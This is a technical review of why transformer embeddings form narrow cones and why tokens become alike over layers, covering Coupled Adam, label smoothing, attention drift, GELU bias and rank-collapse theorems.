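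On the first step, $\hat m$ is the gradient and $\hat v$ is its square, so the ratio $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$ is close to +1 or −1 regardless of the gradient's size. In the three-token example, the steps of +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 become about +1, −1 and −1. These sum to −1, so the mean token vector moves a third of a unit in the direction opposite the hidden state. With 50,000 tokens and one correct answer, it would move almost one unit.

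Later steps are less extreme because $\hat v$ averages over many positions. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that $\hat v$ is then roughly proportional to a token's frequency, with linear fits accounting for 85% of the variation on average. A token's gradient is large mainly when the token is correct, which happens as often as the token occurs. Adam divides by the square root of $\hat v$, so if one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, Adam multiplies its gradient by a factor about 100 times larger.

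Adam's scaling of the steps breaks this balance. Suppose plain gradient descent would move one frequent token by +1 and each of 100 rare tokens by −0.01, for a total of zero. If Adam makes the rare tokens' steps ten times larger relative to the frequent token's, the total becomes +1 − 10 = −9, and the whole table drifts in the direction of the rare tokens' steps. Batch size and weight decay also affect the geometry, as a later section discusses.

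### Coupled Adam

To restore the balance, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk replaced each token's $\hat v$ with the average of $\hat v$ over the whole vocabulary. In the three-token example, the squared gradients are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. The square root of their average is 0.216, so the steps become +1.39, −0.93 and −0.46, which sum to zero. This version, called Coupled Adam, still adapts the step size, but by the same factor for every token. It is used only for the embeddings, with ordinary Adam for the rest of the model.

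They trained pairs of models that differed only in this change. The table shows the loss on test data and the mean-norm ratio, which is 0 when the embeddings are centred, for six of these pairs.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Ratio, Adam | Ratio, Coupled Adam | Loss, Adam | Loss, Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 20 billion | 0.82 | 0.03 | 3.03 | 2.97 |
| 760 million | 20 billion | 0.73 | 0.01 | 2.68 | 2.65 |
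| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 0.45 | 0.03 | 2.433 | 2.448 |
| 2.6 billion | 52 billion | 0.40 | 0.06 | 2.257 | 2.273 |
| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | 0.43 | 0.09 | 2.278 | 2.277 |
| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 0.41 | 0.14 | 2.131 | 2.129 |

The effect on the geometry is large and consistent. In the 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, fell from roughly 330 to roughly 60. The paper reports the inverse of this ratio as a percentage. The correlation between embedding cosines and human judgements of word similarity also rose, from 0.05 to 0.57 in that model and from 0.54 to 0.67 in the largest one.

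Coupled Adam has a small effect on prediction. It helped the smaller models, which Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained three times each. The larger models did slightly worse with it when the amount of data was close to optimal for the computing budget. With four times as much data they did better by 0.001 or 0.002, but each of these results comes from a single run, so a difference this small could easily be chance.

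Another experiment used gradient descent with momentum for the embeddings only. As the theory predicts, the isotropy score rose to 0.98 or 0.99, higher than with Coupled Adam. But the loss was also higher at every data size, even after a search for the best learning rate.

The isotropy score sums $\exp(c \cdot w_v)$ over the vocabulary for several unit directions $c$ and divides the smallest sum by the largest. Because of the exponential, the score depends on the lengths of the embeddings as well as their directions. When Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk divided the shared $\hat v$ by 32, which makes the steps larger, the score fell from 0.83 to 0.01, while the mean-norm ratio rose only from 0.03 to 0.06 and the test loss hardly changed. The reported lengths imply that the average embedding length grew from about 4 to about 20, so most of the apparent loss of isotropy reflects longer embeddings.

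### From the output table to the input table

Only the gradients that a table receives in its output role must sum to zero. In a tied model, the same rows also receive gradients as inputs, which need not sum to zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect this is why the mean still drifted a little in their larger models, though they didn't test this. As evidence, they cite the large Pythia models, which have separate input and output tables and are unusually isotropic. Machina and Mercer, however, attribute that isotropy to the final layer normalisation.

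Tying also carries the drift into the input embeddings. A row receives an input gradient only when its token occurs in the text, but it receives an output gradient at every position. A rare token therefore gets almost all its updates from its output role, which fits the finding by Lopardo and colleagues that a tied table resembles an untied model's output table more than its input table. Shifting every row of the shared table by $\mu$ leaves the softmax unchanged, but it adds $\mu$ to every token vector entering the first block, and the residual connections can carry that component to later blocks.

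Tying the input and output embedding tables can't be the whole cause of the cones inside models. Qwen3-8B has separate tables, yet its contextual embeddings lie in a very narrow cone. The vectors in the input table of the larger Qwen3-32B barely form a cone. In such models, most of the cone must form in the layers between the two tables, and attention is one possible cause.

### Does token frequency drive the effect?

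If the cone comes from rare tokens, a token's position in it should depend on frequency. The blog post *How word frequency affects language models* reports that the strongest singular directions of BERT's input table do correlate with frequency, but only up to about 0.25. It also reports that ELECTRA's contextual embeddings are more isotropic than those of the other models it compares. ELECTRA is an encoder that learns to spot replaced words instead of choosing a word from the vocabulary, though its training differs in other ways too.

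A more direct test is to change how much pull rare tokens receive. Diehl Martinez, Goriely and colleagues (2024) did this in *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* by changing the training target. Normally the correct token has a target of 1 and all others have 0. With syntactic smoothing, the correct token has $1 - \alpha$, and the remaining $\alpha$ is divided among the other tokens according to how similar their grammatical roles are to the correct token's. They measured similarity by counting how often each token occurs as each of 12 parts of speech and taking the cosine between the counts. When another verb is correct, a rare verb's target $y_v$ in the gradient is now above 0, so the rare verb receives a small pull from contexts in which it never appeared.

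They trained a small eight-layer RoBERTa model on about 10 million tokens, chosen to resemble what children hear and read. They measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between 1,000 random pairs of contextual embeddings, averaged over the layers. To measure frequency bias, they gave the model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and recorded how often it scored the grammatical one higher. The bias is the model's accuracy when the grammatical sentence has the more common words, minus its accuracy when that sentence has the rarer ones.

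| Training target | Frequency bias (points) | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.8 | 0.513 |
| Even smoothing, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 2.7 | 0.403 |
| Syntactic smoothing, $\alpha = 0.5$ | −0.2 | 0.338 |
| Syntactic smoothing, $\alpha$ falling from 0.8 to 0 | 5.2 | 0.310 |

Uniform smoothing, which shares $\alpha$ equally among all tokens, accounts for much of the improvement, so a good part of the effect doesn't depend on grammar. The model in the last row finished training with the standard target and still had the lowest average cosine, so early training evidently has a lasting effect on the geometry.

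Diehl Martinez and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between frequency bias and anisotropy, using checkpoints from the second half of training. Smoothing reduces both frequency bias and anisotropy compared with standard training, but across the seven finished models that used some form of it, the published figures have a correlation of only about 0.16. The experiment measures contextual embeddings, so it doesn't show whether the change began in the output table.

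### Frequent tokens and tangent directions

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, explain anisotropy mainly through frequent tokens rather than rare ones. For each token in Pythia, SmolLM2 and the multilingual encoder EuroBERT, they averaged the embedding across training checkpoints, excluding the earliest, and measured how far it was from that average at different checkpoints. In Pythia and SmolLM2, frequent tokens stayed closer to their averages, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and the logarithm of frequency. Adam's larger multipliers for rare tokens may contribute to this pattern, though they don't examine the optimiser.

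Their theory assumes that embeddings near any point lie close to a smooth, curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. A small move from the point has a tangent part, which runs along the plane touching the surface there, and a normal part, which leaves the plane because the surface bends. For a move of length $t$, the normal part grows only with $t^2$. On the Earth, someone who walks 1 km ends up about 8 cm below the plane that touched the ground at the start. After 10 km, the drop is about 8 m, a hundred times as much.

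This affects learning because a linear layer's weight gradient is the average product of an error signal and the layer's input. Inputs close to the centre differ from the centre almost entirely in tangent directions, so the weights mostly learn to respond to those directions. Later error signals then depend even more on the tangent directions, which reinforces the pattern. The effect should be strongest for frequent tokens because they stay close to their centres, and shared weights can spread it to other tokens.

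The derivation shows that the tangent part of the gradient is at most of order $t$ and the normal part at most of order $t^2$. It concludes that the ratio of the normal part to the tangent part is of order $t$, but this doesn't follow, because the tangent part could be far below its bound if the error signals cancel. The derivation also concerns the spread of embeddings around a centre, while Coupled Adam corrects a shift of the mean. The two mechanisms could operate together, and fixing one would not necessarily affect the other.

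Bernas and colleagues tested the prediction on ten models. The true tangent directions are unknown, so they estimated them with the few directions along which a layer's early activations varied most. They compared the strength of the weight gradient in those directions and in an equal number of perpendicular ones. Early in training, the gradient was often ten or more times stronger in the estimated tangent directions. At the last layer of the larger EuroBERT model, the ratio fell from 20.6 in the first 30% of training to 1.6 in the last 30%.

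A high ratio is only weak evidence for the curved surface. The activations are a factor in the weight gradient, so directions in which they vary more tend to have stronger gradients even if the error signals are random and the surface is flat. The test does confirm that learning concentrates on directions that already dominate, which is enough to support the self-reinforcing part of the theory.

EuroBERT fits the frequency pattern poorly. The correlation between frequency and straying was about −0.2 in its 210-million-parameter version and +0.1 in its 610-million-parameter version. Bernas and colleagues call this a weaker instance of the same effect, because the smallest and largest distances in the larger model still shift slightly in the expected direction. But the larger model's correlation has the opposite sign from the one predicted, which is more naturally read as a failure of the prediction.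 They suggest two possible reasons for the poor fit: EuroBERT learns by filling in hidden words, with half the words hidden, and its training data balance many languages, which evens out token frequencies.

Their gradient test suggests that masked-word training alone isn't the reason for EuroBERT's weaker results. ModernCamemBERT, a French encoder that also learns from masked words, had a ratio of 225 at the input of its first layer early in training and 419 late. For the larger EuroBERT, the ratio was 10.7 early and 9.3 late. The balance of languages remains a plausible explanation, but testing it would require training the same encoder on balanced and unbalanced data.

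## Does self-attention produce the cone by itself?

In models such as Qwen3-8B, most of the cone forms between the input and output tables, where attention mixes the tokens of a text. Two papers from 2024 report compatible measurements, although they seem to disagree about whether attention is responsible. One argues that anisotropy is inherent to self-attention and reports cones inside the models, while the other presents transformers that are isotropic in the last layer. Later experiments suggest that attention strengthens a direction the tokens already share, and that a cone can also form without attention.

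### Cones without a vocabulary of rare words

If the cone came only from the loss pushing rare tokens in a common direction, models without many rare tokens should have little or no cone. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this on models that read characters or bytes, and on transformers for speech and images. They ran each model on held-out data and averaged the cosines between random pairs of vectors in every layer. They did the same with convolutional image networks, which combine neighbouring parts of an image through learned filters, for comparison.

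| Models | Test data | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| CharacterBERT, CANINE, MANTa-LM, ByT5 (characters or bytes) | WikiText-103 | Well above 0 in at least one layer of each |
| wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, Whisper (speech) | Common Voice | At least 0.2 in every layer |
| BEiT, DeiT (images) | ImageNet | Well above 0 in some layers |
| ViT, MiT (images) | ImageNet | Low in every layer |
| EfficientNet, ConvNeXt, VAN, CvT (convolutional) | ImageNet | Near 0 |
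| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ImageNet | Above 0, but lower in deeper layers |

In an isotropic cloud of 768-dimensional vectors, 95% of random pairs have a cosine similarity below about 0.06, so even 0.2 is much higher than expected by chance.

The models that use only characters or bytes, for both input and prediction, had even narrower cones than the other character models. This is good evidence that rare words alone don't explain the cone. It doesn't rule out the loss as a cause, because character frequencies are also very uneven. In English, "e" is more than a hundred times as common as "z".

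The image results fit the paper's title less well. ViT and MiT are transformers but have at most a weak cone. Godey and colleagues group CvT with the convolutional networks, but it is a transformer with convolutions added, so its low average is another exception rather than support for a contrast between transformers and convolutional networks. Some of the convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts the mean over a batch of inputs and could hide a cone. But ConvNeXt doesn't use it and is still close to isotropic.

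Godey and colleagues also correlated each layer's average cosine with the length of its mean vector. They found no significant correlation for several models, including GPT-2, HuBERT and CANINE-c, and concluded that anisotropy doesn't always come with a drift away from the origin. However, the length of the mean vector depends on the lengths of the individual vectors as well as their directions. A high average cosine always means that the directions share a component, but the mean vector's length may not correlate with it if vectors are longer in some layers.

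### How a shared drift can sharpen attention

The other half of the argument is about why attention would favour a cone. Each attention head multiplies a token's vector by two learned matrices to get a query and a key. It then takes the dot product of one token's query with another token's key and divides it by a constant to get a score, which softmax turns into an attention weight. Attention is sharp when a few tokens receive most of the weight.

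Godey and colleagues fed 16 sequences of 512 random tokens to a BERT block with random initial weights, adding the same vector to every token. As they lengthened this vector, the queries and keys grew longer, the scores moved away from zero and attention became sharper. The effect was slight when the vector was short. At every length, the block's outputs had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than its inputs.

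Moving all the scores away from zero can't sharpen attention by itself, because softmax depends only on differences. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 give weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and so do scores of 10, 11 and 12. Doubling the differences, to 0, 2 and 4, gives 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87. To see where a drift enters, write each query as the mean query plus a remainder, $\bar q + a_i$, and each key as $\bar k + c_j$. Leaving out the constant, the score is

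$$q_i \cdot k_j = \bar q \cdot \bar k + a_i \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot c_j + a_i \cdot c_j$$

For a given query $i$, the terms containing the mean key $\bar k$ are the same for every key, so they cancel in the softmax, and shifting all the keys by the same vector has no effect. The term $\bar q \cdot c_j$ does differ between keys, and it grows with the length of the mean query $\bar q$. A drift in the queries therefore sharpens attention by making every token attend more to the same keys.

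To see whether such a drift arises in training, Godey and colleagues ran 128 samples of Wikipedia text through training checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of BERT replications. In almost all heads, the mean query and mean key became aligned during training, mostly in the same direction in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last ones. Such alignment is unlikely to arise by chance because each head works in 64 dimensions. In one head, the drift in the same direction began within the first few steps, while in another, the drift in opposite directions began only after 8% of training. Attention also became sharper in every layer during training.

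Godey and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation, and they don't prove that sharp attention requires anisotropy. A drift in the queries also doesn't imply a cone in the contextual embeddings. BERT adds a learned bias to its queries, so the mean query is $W_Q \bar x + b_Q$, where $\bar x$ is the mean of the vectors entering the layer. The queries can drift through $b_Q$ even if $\bar x$ is zero.

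Llama's queries have no such bias, so any drift in them must come from a component shared by the vectors entering the layer. Godey, Devoto and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Filters*, found such a drift in every head they tested in Llama-3.1-8B. The queries drifted along a single direction and averaged about zero along every perpendicular direction. In the vast majority of heads across trained decoders, the keys lay on the opposite side of the origin from the queries.

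A key's position along that direction also predicted how much attention it received, as the term $\bar q \cdot c_j$ implies. Models store the keys of earlier tokens while generating text, and Godey and colleagues used this prediction to discard the keys likely to receive the least attention. With the store compressed 32-fold, they still reached 99% accuracy on a test that requires finding one fact planted in a long text. So trained attention uses a shared query direction, but it could be using a cone that formed for other reasons.

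### The isotropic Pythia models

Machina and Mercer offered the large Pythia models as a counterexample to the claim that anisotropy is inherent to self-attention. The Pythia suite consists of decoders of different sizes trained on the same English data, with published checkpoints from throughout training. Machina and Mercer define isotropy as a uniform distribution around the origin, so a cone is anisotropic even if its points form a round cloud. Ecosyste.ms lists their code as *isotropy_transformers* and describes a fast method for computing cosines and a partition-function measure, the same type of measure as the isotropy score in the Coupled Adam experiments.

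The disagreement comes largely from studying different layers. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) lists Machina and Mercer's paper among studies of last-layer representations. The inherence paper examined every layer and counted a cone found in any of them.

*Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024), a later paper by the team behind the inherence paper, reports the average cosine in each layer of the GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Gemma models. Most layers were anisotropic to some extent at every model size, but last layers were either nearly isotropic or highly anisotropic. Among the Pythia models, only those with 160 million parameters or fewer seemed to have a cone in the last layer. The larger ones had cones in earlier layers and nearly isotropic vectors in the last, so both 2024 papers' measurements can be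 correct.

Machina and Mercer found that training optimises the final layer normalisation of the large Pythia models for isotropy. The layer can increase isotropy because its mean output is $g \odot \bar z + b$, where $g$ and $b$ are the learned scale and shift and $\bar z$ is the mean of the standardised vectors. If training brings $b$ close to $-g \odot \bar z$, the outputs are centred, however narrow the cone was before. In the earlier example of four points around (10, 0), the corresponding shift is (−10, 0). The scale $g$ can also shrink coordinates that vary much more than the others, which makes the centred cloud rounder.

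Exact centring would also rule out the uniformly negative direction on which Gao and colleagues based their account of degeneration, because dot products that average to zero can't all be negative. Layer normalisation can therefore prevent the problem they expected it to make likely. Machina and Mercer likewise conclude that earlier theoretical explanations of anisotropy were insufficient.

The way anisotropy develops during training also fits the earlier theory poorly. Godey and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity in the last layer of the small Pythia models rose abruptly, around the time the models' predictions began to get worse. A steady push on rare tokens would more naturally produce a gradual rise. Machina and Mercer also report that anisotropic models don't develop as earlier work theorised.

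The shape of the embedding cloud doesn't change steadily in one direction during training either. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions the embeddings use, in OLMo models and in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Effective rank fell rapidly at the start of training, in the first of three phases, so the shape of a finished model's embeddings is not simply left over from random initialisation.

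The large Pythia models are counterexamples to the claim that every trained transformer has a cone in every layer. They are consistent with the weaker claim that the architecture tends to produce a cone, which training can then remove. If anything, they are an example of this, because their final normalisation removes a cone.

### Attention or the feed-forward part?

Even the weaker claim is about the whole transformer, not just attention. The untrained BERT block also contained a feed-forward network, so attention alone may not explain the small rise in cosine similarity from its inputs to its outputs.

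Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, separated the effects of self-attention and the feed-forward part. They fed 2,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens to a small untrained GPT-2 and compared the last token's vector from each sequence. Although the sequences were unrelated, these vectors contracted towards one direction, which depended on the random seed. Li and colleagues trace this contraction across sequences to the non-linear function in the feed-forward part.

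That function, GELU, leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. Normally distributed inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 therefore give outputs that average about 0.28. The next linear map turns these positive averages into a fixed vector that every token receives, whatever the text. In this account, attention only narrows the existing cone, by averaging over the tokens of a text, just as averaging tokens into a sentence vector does.

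The contraction also makes untrained models predict some tokens more often than others. Without this bias, a model's top predictions would be spread almost evenly over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The table shows how often the most common top prediction came up on random 1,024-token sequences, for two seeds.

| Untrained model | Seed 42 | Seed 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 | 5.20% | 6.75% |
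| GPT-2 with 1.2 billion parameters | 6.35% | 10.20% |
| Small Llama 2 | 0.07% | 0.07% |

The preference is more than 70 times weaker in Llama than in the GPT-2 of the same size, although Li and colleagues describe it as robust across architectures. Llama has attention too, so attention alone doesn't produce the strong preference. A likely reason is Llama's feed-forward part, which multiplies the output of its non-linear function by a second linear function of the input. In a random network, that second factor is negative about as often as positive, so the products average close to zero and leave little for attention to amplify.

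Enough of the initial bias survives training that Li and colleagues could tell apart trained models that differ only in their random seed. The surviving bias could still account for only a small part of a trained model's cone.

Hybrid models allow a comparison within one trained network. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, studied Jamba2, which interleaves attention layers with Mamba layers. All its layers share the same vocabulary, data and loss, so these can't explain a difference between the two kinds of layer. Using about 500,000 contextual embeddings, they found that the share of variance along the strongest direction rose after each attention layer, while effective rank fell. The Mamba layers that followed gradually reversed both changes. (The paper's text has IsoScore rising after attention as well, which would mean more isotropy and is presumably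 a slip.)

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz conclude that attention is the main cause of this collapse and cite the inherence paper in support. But the share of variance doesn't depend on how far the cloud lies from the origin, so their result shows that attention flattens the cloud, which differs from the shared drift. A few very long vectors could also explain the rise in this share, as they could for the bell-shaped curve in decoders.

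Embeddings from models without attention can have evenly spread variance and still lie in a narrow cone. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that variance was spread much more evenly across directions in Mamba-1.4B and FalconMamba-7B than in the transformers Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B. But in their larger test, Wagh and Singh found that the averaged token outputs of the smaller Mamba they studied lay in a very narrow cone. Vectors spread evenly around a mean far from the origin would produce both results, although the two studies used different models and different vectors.

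*Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (2025) compares four models trained on internet traffic rather than language. The attention-free model, netMamba, had an average cosine between 0.92 and 0.99 across four datasets. The other three had wider cones, with average cosines from 0.69 to 0.88. A network can therefore produce a very narrow cone without attention, though attention may also narrow a cone or flatten a cloud.

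## Why do repeated attention layers make the tokens of a text alike?

The cones in the previous sections involve tokens from different texts. Within a single text, attention makes tokens alike more directly, because each head gives every token an average of the text's tokens, and repeated averaging reduces the differences between them. Residual connections, feed-forward layers and layer normalisation all affect how much these differences shrink, and researchers disagree about whether a complete transformer must over-smooth.

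### Attention as averaging

Let $A$ be the matrix of attention weights, with one row per token. Its entries are positive, and each row sums to 1. A head computes $AXW$, where $X$ is the token matrix and $W$ combines the head's value and output weights. Multiplying by $A$ replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the token vectors, and multiplying by $W$ applies the same linear map to each token separately.

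Suppose that $W = 1$ and that a text has three tokens, each a single number: 0, 1 and 2. Each token gives weight 0.5 to itself and 0.25 to each of the others:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 \\ 1 \\ 1.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The mean is still 1, but the spread between the largest and smallest token has fallen from 2 to 0.5. Each further layer divides the spread by four, so after five layers it is about 0.002.

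The same thing happens with any positive weights. If every weight in a text of $n$ tokens is at least $\epsilon$, each token's new vector includes the same $\epsilon$ share of every token, and only the remaining $1 - n\epsilon$ of the weight can make the new vectors differ. The spread therefore shrinks to at most $1 - n\epsilon$ times its previous value, a factor of 0.25 in the example. Lee (2025) points out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* that softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, however long the text. Sharp attention makes $\epsilon$ smaller, which slows the averaging but doesn't stop it.

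The residual connection adds each token's old value to its average, which gives 0.75, 2 and 3.25. The spread is now 2.5, larger than at the start, but the mean has doubled, so the spread relative to the mean has fallen from 2 to 1.25. Each layer doubles the mean and raises the spread by only a quarter, so after 12 layers the relative spread is about 0.007. For vectors, the relative spread matters more than the spread because it determines how close the cosines are to 1. In this example, the residual connection slows over-smoothing but doesn't prevent it.

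### The collapse of pure attention

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied networks made only of attention layers, without residual connections or feed-forward parts. They proved that the tokens of a text converge to a single vector, a limit known as rank collapse because a matrix with identical rows has rank 1 at most. Let $r_L$ be the distance, after $L$ layers, between the token matrix and the nearest matrix with identical rows. For one head per layer, the theorem is

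$$r_L \le \left(\frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)^{\frac{3^L - 1}{2}} r_0^{\,3^L}$$

where $d_k$ is the dimension of the queries and keys, and $\beta$ is an upper limit on the size of the weights in any layer. With $H$ heads per layer, $\beta H$ replaces $\beta$.

In effect, each layer cubes the distance and multiplies it by $c = 4\beta/\sqrt{d_k}$. If $c = 1$ and the distance starts at 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125, then 0.002, then 0.000000007. This is called doubly exponential convergence because the exponent grows exponentially with depth.

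The cube arises because attention weights depend on the tokens. When queries and keys are split into means and remainders, as earlier, only the product of the two remainders can make two tokens distribute their attention differently. Both remainders shrink as the tokens become alike, so the differences between the tokens' attention weights shrink with the square of $r$. The vectors being averaged also differ only by about $r$, which gives $r^3$ in total. In the three-token example, by contrast, the weights stay fixed, so the spread falls by the same factor in every layer.

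The bound guarantees collapse only if the tokens are already fairly similar. With $c = 1$ and a starting distance of 2, it allows the distance to grow to 8 and then to 512. Dong and colleagues observed collapse well beyond the guaranteed range. Their argument leaves out rotary position encodings, which many current decoders use to make attention depend on the tokens' relative positions. With these encodings, even identical tokens can have different attention weights, so the cubic rate need not hold.

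### What residual connections and feed-forward parts change

With a residual connection, information can skip a layer. If two layers have the same $A$ and $W = 1$, their combined output is

$$(I + A)^2 X = X + 2AX + A^2X$$

This sum contains the original tokens, two copies averaged once, and one copy averaged twice. In a network with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer, $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ paths pass through exactly $l$ attention layers. Short paths can preserve the differences between tokens that long paths lose.

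Dong and colleagues proved that infinitely many choices of weights keep $r$ from shrinking at any depth. The simplest choice sets all value weights to zero, so attention contributes nothing. The proof therefore shows that collapse is avoidable, but not that trained models avoid it.

Their experiments give stronger evidence. They ran 32 excerpts from Wikipedia biographies through three text transformers, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet. Without residual connections, the tokens in all three quickly became alike, before and after training. They also trained small models to memorise labels, sort letters and find the outer points of a set, then tested individual paths through the layers separately. Paths through a single attention layer reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing.

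Feed-forward parts can separate tokens by increasing the distances between them. In the theorem, they multiply $\beta$ by the largest factor by which they can increase a distance. Dong and colleagues conclude that more powerful feed-forward parts slow the collapse, but a larger upper bound shows only that slower collapse is possible. In the three text models, feed-forward parts made little difference once the residual connections were removed. This test may understate their effect, because they received inputs very different from those in training.

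### Attention as a graph

Shi and colleagues analysed a complete BERT block, including its residual connections and layer normalisation. In their graph of tokens, the link from token $i$ to token $j$ has the weight $\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)$, where $q_i$ is token $i$'s query and $k_j$ is token $j$'s key. Dividing each row of link weights by its sum gives the attention matrix $\hat A$.

BERT's upper layers are fairly close to repeated averaging over a fixed graph. A graph network usually reuses the same links in every layer, while attention computes new ones, but the attention patterns of BERT's last eight layers were very similar. Using one attention matrix for all eight lowered the average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, only from 83.8 to 83.4. Sharing one across all 12 layers lowered it to 80.9.

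Their main theorem bounds how much one block can change the distance between the tokens and the nearest set of identical ones:

$$d(H_{l+1}) \le v\,d(H_l), \qquad v = \frac{(1+s^2)(1+\sqrt{\lambda}\,hs)}{\tau_1\tau_2}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $H_l$ is the token matrix after block $l$.
- $d(H_l)$ is the distance from $H_l$ to the nearest matrix with identical rows: the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries.
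- $h$ is the number of attention heads.
- $s$ is the largest singular value of any weight matrix, which is the most that any of these matrices can lengthen a vector.
- $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\hat A^\top(I - ee^\top)\hat A$ for any of the attention matrices, where every entry of the column vector $e$ is $1/\sqrt n$. Its square root is the largest factor by which averaging can multiply $d$. In the three-token example, $\sqrt\lambda = 0.25$.
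- $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the smallest standard deviations by which the block's two layer normalisations divide a token.

Each factor in $v$ corresponds to a step in the block. The attention part adds $h$ averages to the old tokens. The old tokens contribute the 1, and each average multiplies the distance by at most $\sqrt\lambda\,s$. The first normalisation then divides by at least $\tau_1$. The feed-forward part adds the result of two weight matrices to its input, which contributes $1+s^2$, and the second normalisation divides by at least $\tau_2$.

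If $\tau_1\tau_2$ is greater than $(1+s^2)(1+\sqrt\lambda\,hs)$, then $v < 1$ and every block brings the tokens closer together. If $v \ge 1$, the theorem does not establish whether they get closer. In the three-number example, the tokens are 0.75, 2 and 3.25 after the residual connection. Halving them restores the mean to 1 but leaves a spread of 1.25, compared with 2 at the start. Layer normalisation similarly returns vectors to a standard length, which turns a loss of relative spread into a loss of absolute spread.

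To test the condition, Shi and colleagues measured $\tau_1\tau_2$ in the last layer of BERT models fine-tuned for three tasks. They assumed that $s$ was small, dropped the term containing it and compared $\tau_1\tau_2$ with 1. The product exceeded 1 for every example in a sentence-similarity task and for some examples in a grammar task and a question-answering task.

This test is much weaker than the theorem requires, because the full threshold is always above 1. With BERT's 12 heads and $\sqrt\lambda = 0.25$, the threshold is about 1.3 for $s = 0.1$, 3.1 for $s = 0.5$ and 8 for $s = 1$. The test therefore doesn't establish that the theorem applies to any of these examples, although separate cosine measurements show BERT's tokens becoming more alike.

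### Why the papers disagree about layer normalisation

Shi and colleagues hold layer normalisation partly responsible for over-smoothing. Dong and colleagues, however, concluded that it plays no role in rank collapse. They treated normalisation as a rescaling of the token matrix's columns, absorbed it into the weight matrix $W$ and noted that multiplying by a matrix can't increase rank.

Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, identified an error in this argument. Layer normalisation divides each token by that token's own standard deviation, so it rescales rows, which $W$ can't absorb. Shi and colleagues objected instead that rank is too coarse a measure, because two almost identical tokens have rank 2, just as two perpendicular ones do. Normalisation can keep tokens apart by repeatedly enlarging small differences, without increasing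 the rank.

The proof by Shi and colleagues also rescales columns, but its conclusion still holds when this is corrected to rescale each token. Ignoring the learned scale, if every token has a standard deviation of at least $\tau$, dividing each token by its own standard deviation makes the distance between any two tokens at most $1/\tau$ times what it was.

This also helps explain why normalisation can either shrink or enlarge the differences between tokens. Adding a head's output to the old token often gives a longer vector, with a standard deviation above 1, so normalisation shrinks the differences. Without a residual connection, averaging tends to shorten the vectors, and normalisation can then enlarge the differences as it restores their length.

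### Masks and stable differences

The proof by Dong and colleagues requires every token to attend to every other, which excludes decoders. Wu and colleagues extended the collapse result to masked attention without residual connections or normalisation. Their result requires only one token whose information can reach all the others, either directly or over several layers. The first token in a decoder meets this condition. For example, if the first token stays at 0, and the second starts at 2 and gives both tokens equal weight, the second becomes 1, then 0.5, then 0.25 over successive layers.

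Provided that the weights stay bounded, the distance from identical tokens after $t$ layers is at most

$$C(1-\epsilon^r)^{t/r}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\epsilon$ is the smallest weight on any permitted link. The radius $r$ is the number of layers that information from the central token needs to reach the farthest token. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, the bound falls by 25% per layer for $r = 1$ but by only about 3% for $r = 2$. A decoder with full causal attention has $r = 1$. If each token in a 128-token text can attend only to itself and the token before it, $r = 127$.

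Wu and colleagues tested this on 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts, using a version of BERT reduced to its attention layers. The tokens converged exponentially under all four attention masks, but more slowly under masks that restricted attention to nearby tokens.

Adding normalisation can change the outcome. They model it as dividing each token by its length, as many current language models do. If the value matrices only rotate or reflect vectors, linearly independent tokens still collapse exponentially. Other value matrices can keep tokens apart permanently, as in this two-token example with a causal mask:

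$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let the first token be (0, 1) and the second (−0.5, −0.87). The first token doesn't change. For the second, attention averages the two tokens to get (−0.25, 0.07), which the value matrix turns into (−0.25, −0.43). Normalisation doubles the length of this vector, which returns it to (−0.5, −0.87), so the tokens stay 150° apart at any depth. Without normalisation, the second token would drift towards the first.

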